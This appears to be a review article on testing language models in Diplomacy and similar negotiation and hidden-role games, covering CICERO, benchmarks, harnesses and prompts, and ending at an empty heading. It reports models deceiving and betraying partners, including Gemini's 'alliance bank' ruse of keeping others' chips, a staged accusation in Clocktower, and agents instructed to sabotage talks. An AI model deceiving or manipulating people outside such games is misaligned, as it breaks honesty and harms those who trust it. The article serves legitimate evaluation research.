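# Testing language models in full-press Diplomacy and other multi-party negotiation games

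## The game, CICERO, and the move to general language models

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer devised it in the 1950s and published it in 1959. The players bargain in private, make promises that no rule enforces, and then all move at the same time. Since 2022, researchers have tested large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in Diplomacy and other multi-party negotiation games. They want to measure how well a model builds alliances, whether it keeps its promises, and when it betrays a partner.

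### How the game works

Each player controls one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Of the map's 75 provinces, 34 are supply centres, and a power can keep one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre it holds. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three each, leaving twelve neutral. The powers capture these quickly, and after that a power can grow only by taking centres from another. The first power to hold 18 centres, a majority, wins outright, which players call a solo. Otherwise, the survivors can agree to share a draw, or the group can stop after a set number of turns.

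Each turn begins with negotiation, for which the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), allows half an hour on the first turn and fifteen minutes on each later one. Players may talk in small groups in another room, write treaties, spread rumours or eavesdrop, and nothing they say or sign binds them. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit to hold, move to a neighbouring province, support another unit or, for a fleet at sea, convoy an army across the water. Everyone reveals their orders at the same time. Two turns, Spring and Fall, make a game year, and a power gains a centre only by occupying it at the end of a Fall turn.

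Chance plays no part once the players have drawn lots for their countries. Every unit has a strength of 1, and each valid support adds 1 to the unit that receives it. An attack succeeds only if it is stronger than whatever opposes it; if the forces are equal, the units stay where they are. An unsupported unit therefore cannot push another unsupported unit out of a province. A power with three or four units seldom has enough of them in the right place to attack alone, so it usually has to persuade a neighbour to support it.

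Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and wants Belgium, a supply centre where an English army is holding. A French attack alone would fail at 1 against 1. Germany has an army in Ruhr, which also borders Belgium, and promises to help. France orders its army to Belgium. If Germany orders its army to support that move, France attacks with 2 against 1 and the English army has to retreat or disband.

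But France cannot see Germany's orders when it writes its own. Suppose Germany also has an army in Munich and, instead of supporting France, orders its army in Ruhr to move into Burgundy with support from Munich. The French army attacks Belgium alone and fails, so it is still in Burgundy, and the German attack drives it out, 2 against 1. Players call such an attack on an ally a stab. The rulebook's sample game has nearly the same collision in Fall 1902, when a German army from Ruhr, supported from Munich, drives out a French army that is trying to move from Burgundy to Belgium.

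Support can also fail without any betrayal. If an English army in Holland attacks Ruhr, it cuts the German support even if the attack fails, and the French move on Belgium stalls although Germany did what it had promised. A support order must also match the supported move exactly, so confusion over which French unit is moving to Belgium has the same effect. Anyone who wants to know whether an ally kept a promise therefore has to read the orders, not just the map.

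Diplomacy with free negotiation is called full press. In no press, which players also call Gunboat, the seven players may not communicate at all. They can still coordinate to some extent, by supporting a neighbour's unit unasked and hoping the neighbour takes the hint, but they cannot make promises or tell lies. Most early AI work used no press. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) traces this work from DipNet, a 2019 neural network that imitated human players, through systems that added learning from self-play and a search for good orders. Experts learned from the best of these systems. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a strong player who worked with Meta's researchers, recalls that their no-press program Diplodocus tended to play Germany mainly with fleets, although Germany is traditionally an army power.

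### CICERO

CICERO was Meta's program for the full game. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a difficulty that chess and Go do not have. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays against itself for long enough can converge on a strategy that no opponent beats on average. Self-play has no such guarantee in a game with seven players who need one another's help, and the program may settle on habits that make sense only to copies of itself. Meta's researchers had already seen this happen without dialogue. A self-play agent that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did badly in games with several people because it did not behave as a human ally would expect.

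CICERO was built using records of 125,261 human games from the website webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with about 12.9 million messages in total. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) wrote CICERO's messages. It was trained first on internet text and then on these conversations. A separate planning engine chose the moves and guided what the language model wrote.

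The link between the two was what the researchers call an intent, a set of planned orders for CICERO and for the player it was writing to. In the Burgundy case, an intent might pair the French move to Belgium with German support from Ruhr, and the language model would turn that into a request for the support. Training the model required human messages labelled with intents. To produce the labels, the researchers trained a second model on exchanges that looked truthful and used it to infer which orders each message implied. The orders people went on to play would have been poor labels because people lie and change their minds. When experts rated messages written for 126 game situations, they found 93% consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 76% for a version that was given neither the intents nor the board.

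The planning engine had to predict six other people. It assumed that each player *i* wants to do well but also tends to play as humans usually do, and it gave each the following quantity to maximise:

U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, the probability of each set of orders it might give, and π_−i is everyone else's policies. The term u_i is the player's expected value from the resulting position. The policy τ_i is what a model that imitates humans would predict from the board and the conversation so far, and D_KL measures how far π_i strays from it. Raising λ shifts the prediction from play for advantage toward typical human play. CICERO used a much smaller λ to choose its own orders than to predict other players' orders.

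Messages affected the calculation through τ_i. If England promised to withdraw from the Channel, the imitation model raised the probability of that withdrawal and the plan shifted with it. CICERO relied on the value term, rather than trying to label messages as lies, to correct for promises that a player would gain by breaking and to reject proposals that would hurt its own position. In one example, England offered to leave the Channel if France, played by CICERO, cleared its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO pulled back a fleet but left the armies where they were. The engine recomputed its intents whenever CICERO sent or received a message. Before sending anything, CICERO filtered out drafts that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave too much away to an enemy.

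Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league whose members did not know that one player was a program. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. An equal split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3%. CICERO ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played five or more. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

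This result was strong, but it came from "blitz" Diplomacy, in which players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and games finished within two hours. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped hide CICERO's occasional muddled messages, and they expect longer formats to be harder. CICERO also weighed a conversation only by its effect on the current turn's orders and did not model how a message might build or spoil a relationship over several years of play. Its messages were largely honest by design. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) concluded from two dozen further games with people that CICERO owed its wins more to strategy than to communication.

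### Successors, and models nobody trained for the game

Later Diplomacy agents were built to match CICERO with less human data. Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, gave a general language model modules for reading other players' intentions, setting sub-goals, negotiating and remembering earlier games. The agent gained experience by playing against itself and used no human game records. In full-press games where Richelieu and CICERO divided the seven powers between them, each Richelieu power won 6.7% to 6.8% of the time and each CICERO power 6.0% to 6.1%. The rates are low because more than half of the games had no outright winner. Guan and colleagues typically ran 1,000 games per comparison, so chance could easily produce a gap of less than one percentage point. Their tests with modules removed are more informative. GPT-4 with none of the modules won 0.4% of its games against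 CICERO and was wiped out or beaten in 94.6%. Adding sub-goals raised the win rate from 0.7% to 3.3%, and then adding the negotiation module raised it by only half a percentage point.

DipLLM is a no-press system, so its results don't measure negotiation. Xu and colleagues wanted to address the number of possible orders, which they estimated at between 10^21 and 10^64 a turn. They had a language model choose orders for one unit at a time, taking its earlier choices into account, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on positions that an older program and a search algorithm had generated. By their estimate, this took 1.5% of the data used to train CICERO. In a mixed pool of programs, DipLLM scored 23.0% to CICERO's 20.8%, with CICERO's search switched off to save time. In a separate test against CICERO with search on, DipLLM won more than its one-seventh share. The same language model without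 the extra training, choosing all its orders at once, was eliminated in 95.7% of its games against six copies of DipNet.

In these two studies, an ordinary language model looked very weak at Diplomacy when playing against specialists. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, had already run games in which general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 played copies of themselves, given only a prompt with the rules, the board and the recent messages. Most of those games used a variant that rewards peace, but some used the standard rules. In June 2025 the media company Every launched *AI Diplomacy*, a live-streamed series of games with seven players each, drawn from a pool of 18 general models. Two months later Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, described software that let even a 24-billion-parameter model, small enough for a good home computer,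 reliably finish full-press games without being trained for them, at about a dollar a game.

That made the game a cheap test and changed what it measures. CICERO's score described a system built only for Diplomacy, in which a planning engine chose the orders and largely determined the messages. A general model writes both the promises and the orders that keep or break them. Nobody has trained it specifically to imitate Diplomacy players, so its behavior comes from its general training and the evaluator's prompt. People also use the same model for other work, so a tendency to lie in the game might matter to someone who has never played. Researchers can run a game with seven different models and repeat the test when new ones come out. Some now use the game simply as a tool for studying something else. For example, *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) uses the peace-rewarding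 variant to evaluate machine translation.

### What evaluators want to know

The recurring questions in this work are whether a model can win, whether it keeps its promises, and whether either is evidence of its ability to build coalitions.

Winning is the easiest to observe, but which model wins can depend on whether the players may talk. Duffy and colleagues had o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, each play France against the same six opponents. In no press, o3 finished 3.1 points ahead on the study's own scale, a gap unlikely to be luck (p = 0.021). In full press, its lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could well be chance (p = 0.79). Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. This is a guess based on about twenty games per model, but if it is right, skill at making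 friends can leave a player with fewer centres.

Every said it wanted to know whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their promises in a contest or lie to win. The rules make the answer hard to interpret. The official rulebook describes a game of "promises kept, and promises broken", so betrayal is allowed, as bluffing is in poker, and a model that betrays an ally may just be playing properly. To draw useful conclusions, an evaluator has to compare what a model told its neighbours with the orders it then gave. Much of the research has not gone that far. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) observes that many studies of language models in the game focus on the outcome and leave the negotiation comparatively unexplored.

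The link to coalition-building is the hardest to establish. In its favour, players have to win trust through open-ended conversation with people who have good reason to withhold it. The US defence research agency DARPA has considered this close enough to real diplomacy to fund work on AI Diplomacy as a way to improve the diplomatic process. Guan and colleagues, who built a strong AI player, are more cautious. They note that everything in the game except the private conversations is public and certain, and the moves are limited, whereas real diplomats work with incomplete information and almost unlimited options.

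Mukobi and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that standard Diplomacy is zero-sum. Two powers can help each other for a while, but only at the expense of the other five, and no arrangement leaves all seven better off. The researchers expect a skilled player to put more effort into deceiving and undermining others than into finding goals that everyone shares. A coalition government or a climate treaty, by contrast, is supposed to produce something its members could not have had separately. A high score in standard Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence of skill at reaching that kind of agreement, and testing that skill may require a game with different rules.

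## Choosing a negotiation game

A Diplomacy player has to find partners, judge whether they are lying, agree on a plan, decide whether to honour it, and then write orders that work on the map. When a model loses, an evaluator can't tell from the final score which of these went wrong. Smaller games leave out some of these tasks. They differ mainly in whether players can talk in private, whether agreements are binding, whether one player can gain only if another loses, and who decides which players are on the same side.

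### Scorable negotiation: finding a deal

Teachers of negotiation have long used scorable games, exercises in which each party has a secret score sheet. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) turned one of these games into a test for language models, often called LLM-Deliberation. Six parties negotiate over a building project. In one version, a company, Eventix, wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen, and the Ministry of Culture and Sport would help pay for it. The other parties are the governor, the local workers' union, the neighbouring cities and an environmental group. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

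Each party can score at most 100 points and has a minimum it needs to reach. A deal passes if at least five of the six parties, including Eventix and the ministry, reach their minimums, so those two each have a veto. In the base game, 55 of the 720 deals pass, and only 12 meet all six minimums.

Eventix needs 55 points. In one game GPT-4, playing Eventix, first considered a deal close to what the others seemed to want and then revised it:

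| Issue | First idea | Points for Eventix | Revised offer | Points for Eventix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | £1.5 billion | 29 | £2 billion | 35 |
| Location of buildings | Onshore | 0 | Onshore | 0 |
| Environment | Enhanced | 0 | Enhanced | 0 |
| Compensation to neighbouring cities | £200 million | 10 | £100 million | 15 |
| Union workers to others | 2 to 1 | 5 | 2 to 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **44** | | **55** |

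The revision gets Eventix to its minimum, but at other parties' expense. The ministry, which also has a veto, had suggested the smaller grant, and the neighbouring cities now get half as much. Eventix can't see their score sheets, so it has to infer from what they say whether they will still accept.

The total payoff isn't fixed, because the parties care about different things. Reserving all the jobs for union members would give the union 42 points and lower Eventix's score by at most 17. Both also prefer a larger grant. A good negotiator looks for exchanges like this, but in standard Diplomacy no exchange can benefit all the players at once.

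Eventix opens with its ideal deal. The models then take 24 public turns, and each model sees the last six messages and has a private space for calculations. At the end Eventix makes a final offer, and the score sheets determine whether it passes. The game ends there, so nobody can break the agreement. It tests whether models can find an acceptable deal, but an evaluator who wants to study betrayal needs a different game.

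Abdelnabi and colleagues ran each condition 20 times. With GPT-4 in every seat, 81% of games ended in a passing deal and 33% in one that satisfied all six parties. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 20% and 8%. When GPT-3.5 played Eventix among five GPT-4 players, success fell to 50%, which left the whole group worse off. In Diplomacy, by contrast, players can benefit from a neighbour's weakness.

The researchers could also make the game harder by raising the parties' minimums. When only 17 deals would pass, GPT-4's success rate fell to 30%. Evaluators may need a harder version because newer models have nearly solved the base game. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with more models in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, and two open reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1 reached a passing deal in 90% and 95% of games.

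The paper's simplest comparison is with a program that uses no language. Each party in turn takes a deal already on the table and improves it for itself, one issue at a time in random order, until it reaches its own minimum. This program found a passing deal in 63% of base games and a unanimous one in 47%, more than GPT-4's 33%. A high score is therefore poor evidence of persuasion, since a simple program can earn a respectable one without exchanging any arguments.

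The ranking of models also depended on which version of the game they played. Mistral-Small beat Qwen2.5-72B 40% to 30% in one version and lost 0% to 80% in another. GPT-4o mini's score ranged from 5% to 65% depending on which reasoning steps the prompt asked for, while Qwen's stayed between 80% and 95%. With 20 games per condition, each game is worth five percentage points, so the ten-point gap could easily be chance, but the larger swings are very unlikely to be.

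Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found discrepancies between the original paper and its code. According to the paper, a deal has to exceed a party's minimum, but the code also accepts one that equals it. The revised offer in the table, at exactly 55, therefore passes in the code but fails under the paper's rule. The evaluation script lowered Eventix's minimum by 10 points in every game, although under the prompts Eventix was due that bonus only for a unanimous deal.

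The same game can test sabotage. Abdelnabi and colleagues told one party to wreck the talks by isolating another, and in some games they named a specific target. Success fell from 81% to 63% without a named target and to 58% with one. The attack worked best when the saboteur wanted the same things as the two parties with vetoes, because it could then form a coalition with them against the target. But Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did not find this drop in success in the two models they tried. Qwen succeeded as often with a saboteur as without one, and GPT-4o mini reached more deals with one, 70% to 90% compared with 55%.

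An evaluator who wants to know how far a model falls short of the best possible play may need only a two-party game with a known solution. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 auctions per model under rules that make it best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. One model did so every time and the other in only 3.3% of trials, although the item always went to the right bidder with both models. Their three-party allocation task succeeded in just 4.2% of trials, too few to use.

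### So Long Sucker: alliances that have to break

So Long Sucker brings back betrayal, because allies help players survive but only one player can win. Four game theorists, including John Nash, designed the four-player game in 1950. Each player has chips of one colour, and they take turns adding a chip to a pile. A chip that matches the one beneath it captures the pile. Players who run out of chips must persuade someone to give them more or leave the game, and the last player left wins.

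That makes betrayal necessary, though perhaps not lying. A reader commenting on *So Long Sucker*, the post that introduced the AI version, pointed out that players could in principle bargain openly about betrayal, for example by saying "help me now, and I'll turn on you later with some probability". An evaluator using the game should record broken promises separately from attacks on former partners, because attacking someone who was promised nothing is ordinary play.

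The project behind the post ran its first games in January 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Its main finding was that the ranking reverses as the game gets longer. With three chips per player, a game lasts about 17 turns, and GPT-OSS won 67% of games while Gemini won 9%. With seven chips and about 55 turns, GPT-OSS won 10% and Gemini won 90%. The author concludes that short tests underestimate a model's capacity to deceive.

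But these figures mix two kinds of game. The project played some games in silence and let the models talk in others, and the full results in Apart Research's *Deception Scales* show that the headline compares short silent games with long talking ones. Like for like, the win rates are:

| Model | Silent, 3 chips | Silent, 7 chips | Talking, 3 chips | Talking, 7 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 20% | 32.6% | 10% |
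| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 70% | 34.9% | 90% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 0% | 16.3% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 10% | 16.3% | 0% |

The ranking reverses in the silent games, but in the talking games the two leading models start almost level and then move apart. The reversal undermines the author's explanation, because a model that cannot send messages cannot win by talking. Something other than spoken deception raised Gemini from 9% to 70% in the silent games, perhaps better planning over a longer game.

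Conversation seems to have mattered most in the short games, where it raised Gemini's win rate from 9% to 35% and halved GPT-OSS's. Anyone measuring what conversation adds should compare games of the same length with and without it.

The samples are small: *SLS-Bench v1*, the project's own ranking, lists 43 games with three chips, 20 with five and only 10 with seven. The silent results match those counts, and so do the talking percentages, so Gemini's 90% with seven chips is nine wins in ten games. Its rise from 15 wins in 43 talking games is too large to put down to luck, but GPT-OSS's fall from 14 in 43 to one in ten could be luck. The ranking page is labelled exploratory and states that the models did not all face the same opponents. A planned second version would put each model in one seat against the same three opponents, for at least 20 games per setting.

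*We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that humans won 535 (88.4%) of the 605 games that members of the public completed against three AI opponents between 19 January and 19 February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, which had won 70% of the long silent games against other models, won 3.7% against people.

The project's explanation is that AI deception works on other AIs but fails on humans. Its best example is the "alliance bank", in which Gemini offered to hold other players' chips, promised to return them, and then declared the bank closed. The phrase appeared 23 times in Gemini's games against weaker models and seven times in the games with people. It never appeared in 16 games among four copies of Gemini, which took turns fairly and won about equally often.

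However, the drop from 70% to 3.7% does not reliably measure failed deception, because the human games had a different mix of models and the project does not report how many chips those games used. Three AI players also had to share the few games that humans lost, so each would average about 4% even if all three were equally good liars. The project's analysis suggests that people won mostly by letting the models fight one another. When an AI player captured a pile, it targeted another AI 86% of the time. Choosing at random would give about 67% with two AI rivals and one human still in the game. One person who tried the game also complained that Kimi kept losing track of who held which chips, and an opponent like that is easy to beat without detecting any lies.

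There is some doubt about the 88.4% figure because only about one session in ten was finished. The project concludes that people didn't quit because they were losing, since only 0.7% of those who quit after at least one turn had already been eliminated. But players can be losing well before they are eliminated, and may quit then. Given the size of the margin, people probably do beat these models, but it is unknown whether they would beat the stronger models released since.

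### Clocktower and Werewolf: lying for an assigned team

Players choose whom to betray in So Long Sucker and Diplomacy, but in a hidden-team game they are assigned to sides from the start. Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf and Mafia, secretly divides the players into a good team and a smaller evil one led by a Demon. The evil players know one another, while the good players don't know whom to trust. Each day the group votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins by killing off the good team first. Most players have a special role, such as the Undertaker, who learns the role of an executed player.

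Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, reports 386 games of this kind between recent models, in a test known as Clocktower Bench. Copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another the whole evil team. The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

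GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which corresponds to winning about 92% of the time. Patel takes this as a sign of rapid progress in long-term planning and in coordination between models.

In one example of that coordination, GPT-6 Astra was playing evil, and its Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that gets clues about who is evil. An evil teammate, whose power would still help the team after his death, privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good players executed him, and their real Undertaker confirmed that he had been evil. From then on they trusted the Demon more than anyone else, and evil won.

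A plot like this requires planning, private messages and a good sense of what other players will find convincing, but the Demon doesn't have to wonder whether its teammate is loyal, because the two win or lose together. In Clocktower Bench they are also copies of the same model, so the results can't show how well a model would work with an unfamiliar partner.

A single rating also combines skill at lying with skill at catching liars, because every model has to do both over a series of games. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* ("The benchmark where AIs lie to win"), attributes OpenAI's lead in Patel's results to its play on the good side, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence, and describes OpenAI and Anthropic as nearly level at lying. If so, the top-ranked models are the hardest to fool, whereas the post's title suggests they are the best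 liars.

Clocktower Radio, a separate ranking with eight players per game, lists each model's win rates as good and as evil. After 1,560 games, MiMo-V2.5-Pro ranked first, winning 83% of its games as good and 50% as evil. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked sixth but won 63% as evil. The margins of error on their overall ratings overlap, so their order is uncertain. Since the good side won 60% of all games, a fair comparison also has to balance how often each model plays each side. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, each match consists of two games with the same roles, and the models swap teams between them.

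Werewolf is a simpler version of the same test. In February 2026, Google DeepMind added it to Kaggle Game Arena, a public site where models compete at games. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes it as a way to test whether a model can detect manipulation and how well it can deceive, without real-world stakes. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led at launch. Another Werewolf ranking, *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, rates each model separately as a wolf and as a villager, which is more useful to someone who cares about only deception or only detection.

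Hidden-team games have an advantage over Diplomacy for studying lying because the software has a record of each player's role and can identify false claims about it, such as a Demon claiming to be the Investigator. In Diplomacy, a French player who promises to support England and then doesn't may have lied, or may have changed its mind after hearing from Germany. But the Demon is following the game's instructions when it lies, so its performance shows how well the model can deceive and is little evidence of whether it would choose to.

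Diplomacy gives a model some choice about whether to deceive. Nobody assigns allies, a player can do well for several game years without breaking its word, and a promise tests a player's honesty only when breaking it would be to the player's advantage. Still, models may have learned from human players that lying is expected in Diplomacy. To find out whether models deceive without that cue, an evaluator should choose a game whose instructions don't mention deception. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues used a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts didn't refer to deception or strategy. They classed 28.65% of messages as deceptive when the agents' goals were fully aligned, compared with 21.65% when the agents were competing. This surprising result suggests that competition is not the only thing that leads models to mislead one another.

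### When Diplomacy is worth its cost

The main differences are easier to see side by side:

| Game | Players | Private messages | Do agreements bind? | Total payoff | Length | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorable negotiation | 6 | No | Only the final deal | Depends on the deal | 24 turns and a final offer | 26 model calls |
| So Long Sucker | 4 | No, chat is public | No | One winner | 17 to 55 turns on average | At least one model call per turn |
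| Blood on the Clocktower | 8 in one version | Yes | No | One team wins | Until one team wins | Up to about $50 |
| Full-press Diplomacy | 7 | Yes | No | Fixed: 34 centres | Until a solo, a draw or an agreed stop | About $1 with a small model |

The two dollar figures are not directly comparable. Patel spent about $20,000 building the software and playing the games, many of them with the most expensive models available. The $50 figure is that sum divided by 386. Duffy and colleagues gave the Diplomacy figure for a small model, and a frontier model that reasons at length before every message would cost far more. Diplomacy also needs more preparation, because the evaluator has to describe the map to the model and check that its orders are legal.

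Diplomacy takes extra work, but it lets players create their own relationships. Seven powers form 21 pairs, and each pair can talk in private. France can promise Belgium to England in one conversation and to Germany in another, and both will find out when the orders are revealed. It can also keep its word to a neighbour for several years, then attack when that neighbour leaves a border open. No other game in the table combines private talk, freely chosen allies and promises that players keep or break in their next orders. Diplomacy is worth the extra work for studying whom a model chooses as an ally, how it juggles commitments to rivals, or what makes it turn on a partner.

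For most narrower questions, another game is a better choice than Diplomacy. To test whether a model can find a deal among parties with different priorities, an evaluator should use a scorable game, with the lowest score each party will accept set high enough to challenge current models, and a program that doesn't use language as a baseline. Clocktower or Werewolf is a better test of telling or detecting lies, provided each side's results are reported separately. So Long Sucker suits a study of how alliances end, and it is short enough to play hundreds of times both with and without talk.

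Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that rewards peace, suits tests of agreements that benefit everyone. It keeps the map and the private talks but lets all seven powers do well. For negotiations in which each step commits the parties, an evaluator could start from the benchmark in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which players can never withdraw a commitment.

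## Turning the board into text and prompts

A language model reads and writes text, so it needs software, which researchers call a harness, to play Diplomacy. The harness describes the position in words, carries messages between the players and turns each reply into orders. Duffy and colleagues presented their harness at the AAAI conference in 2026 and published the wording of its main prompts, so an evaluator can check how much the harness shapes a model's play.

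### One turn, step by step

The harness is built around the Python Diplomacy engine, an existing program that tracks the units and supply centres, checks that orders are legal, and works out the combined result of everyone's orders.

It is sensible to leave that last job to the engine, because language models make mistakes at it. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol positions from human games along with every player's orders, and asked for the next board. The model had no map or list of legal orders and ran at a low reasoning setting. It got the whole board right in 40.5% of all cases, but in only 10.1% of movement phases, when attacks and supports collide. It put most units in the right place, but one misplaced unit can determine whether an attack succeeds.

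Each turn, Duffy and colleagues' harness builds a prompt from the engine's data. The prompt gives the date, the position of every unit, the owner of every centre, and the orders that all the powers gave in earlier turns, with their results. It also contains the model's own goals, its private diary and its current view of each rival. For each territory the model holds with a unit, the harness adds a block of local detail. An invented block for the French army in Burgundy, which wants to take Belgium from England with German help, might look like this:

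```
Territory BUR (LAND)
Units present: A BUR (FRANCE, you)
Adjacent territories:
  BEL (supply centre, ENGLAND)   MUN (supply centre, GERMANY)
  PAR, MAR (supply centres, yours)   GAS, PIC, RUH
Nearest units (not yours):
  A BEL (ENGLAND), path BUR->BEL
  A RUH (GERMANY), path BUR->RUH
  A MUN (GERMANY), path BUR->MUN
Nearest supply centres (not yours):
  BEL (ENGLAND), path BUR->BEL
  MUN (GERMANY), path BUR->MUN
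Some possible orders:
  A BUR - BEL (occupied by ENGLAND)
      Available support: A RUH S A BUR - BEL
  A BUR - PIC (unoccupied)
  A BUR H
```

A stands for army, S for support and H for hold. The software finds the shortest paths separately for armies and fleets, because an army cannot cross water without a convoy. A person would see all of this at a glance on the map.

The details included in the prompt affect negotiation as well as tactics. France's block shows that the German army in Ruhr could support the attack, so France knows what to ask for. But Germany's list of possible orders omits that support, because the harness lists only supports for a player's own units. To help France, the model playing Germany has to work out the order and write it correctly without seeing it on the list. This makes keeping a promise to an ally harder than moving one's own army, and a model can break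 such a promise by mistake rather than through deception.

The text can also contain errors. One example in the paper lists Tyrolia among the supply centres nearest to Venice, although Tyrolia is not a supply centre on the standard map. If the same mistake occurred in real games, a model playing Italy might have moved a unit there expecting to gain a centre. Evaluators should check a sample of the generated text against the map before they pay for a long series of games.

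The models then negotiate in rounds. Duffy and colleagues allowed three per turn in their main tests. In each round, all seven models write at the same time, and each can address one power or all the others. A model can't answer a message until the next round, so a proposal, a reply and a confirmation use up all three. If Germany refuses a French proposal in the second round, France can write to England in the third, but it has no round left to persuade England if England hesitates.

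After a round, each model writes a private summary of what the players agreed. It states which orders it plans to give and whether it intends to keep its agreements, and it updates its goals. It also labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. The prompt includes a warning that the model will not have the full negotiation log when it writes its orders. The model may therefore lose track of a promise it leaves out of its summary, a problem that a human player with a notebook would not have. The summary also gives the evaluator a record of what the model intended before it moved.

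The model then writes out its reasoning, followed by its orders in a fixed format. If it takes longer than 30 seconds, produces garbled output or gives an illegal order, the harness prompts it again. If the retry also fails, the unit holds, or in a negotiation round the model sends nothing.

A hold can therefore mean that the model chose to stay put, ran out of time or wrote the order incorrectly. Germany may seem to have betrayed France when it only garbled a support order. The time limit could also penalise models that reason at length before answering.

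In the main tests, the engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders, depending on the model. Duffy and colleagues expected high error rates from general chat models. Most models made more errors as they gained units, although OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro hardly did. At an error rate of 10%, a power with eight units would have at least one order rejected in 57% of its turns, assuming the errors are independent. A winning model may therefore begin to look unreliable simply because it has more orders to write.

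### Prompts that urge attack

In early trials the models were too passive. Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. Duffy and colleagues suspect that it had seen little Diplomacy strategy in training. They wrote three successively more aggressive prompts:

| Prompt | Main change | Mistral-Small's hold rate |
|---|---|---|
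| Starting point | None | 58.9% |
| Version 1 | A list of priorities: support your own attacks first and your allies' moves second | 45.8% |
| Version 2 | An argument that holding wastes turns and that even failed attacks tie down an enemy | 40.8% |
| Version 3 | Absolute language, a demand to name the centres it will capture, and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

The third version includes the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards". With this prompt, 66.1% of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. Devstral-Small, a model of the same size from the same company, won nine out of ten games as France, up from three before, and captured nearly twice as many centres. If the prompt had made no difference, a gap that wide would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

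Moves also succeeded more often with each version, and Mistral-Small's success rate for support orders rose by 18% with the third. That version combined encouragement to attack with extra examples of how to do it, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Duffy and colleagues went back to simpler prompts for ranking models, to avoid biasing the models' behaviour. But these prompts still instructed the model to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds, and they set the goal as 18 supply centres, adding "Nothing else will do". A model that attacks its neighbours may therefore be aggressive or just following instructions. Settling for a peaceful draw goes against the prompt, although a draw is a legitimate result in Diplomacy.

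Models also differ in how much they respond to such instructions. According to Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (2025), prompting for more aggression turned OpenAI's GPT-5 from an easily beaten player into a strong one, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was strong without any special prompt. An evaluator who tried only the milder prompt would have underestimated GPT-5, while using only the aggressive prompt might have hidden how well Claude played without it.

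Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, raised a model's score with a different kind of advice. They described how a Qwen3 model's behaviour changed as they trained it on the game, then gave ten of those descriptions as hints to a Qwen3 model that had not been trained on it. Playing France, this model raised its average score on Duffy and colleagues' scale from 38.20 to 43.65 with the hints. The paper describes ten games with the hints and ten without, and reports p = 0.006, but that value fits twenty games in each group. With ten, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value slightly above 0.05, so the evidence for the improvement is weaker than the reported value suggests.

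### Replaying a single moment

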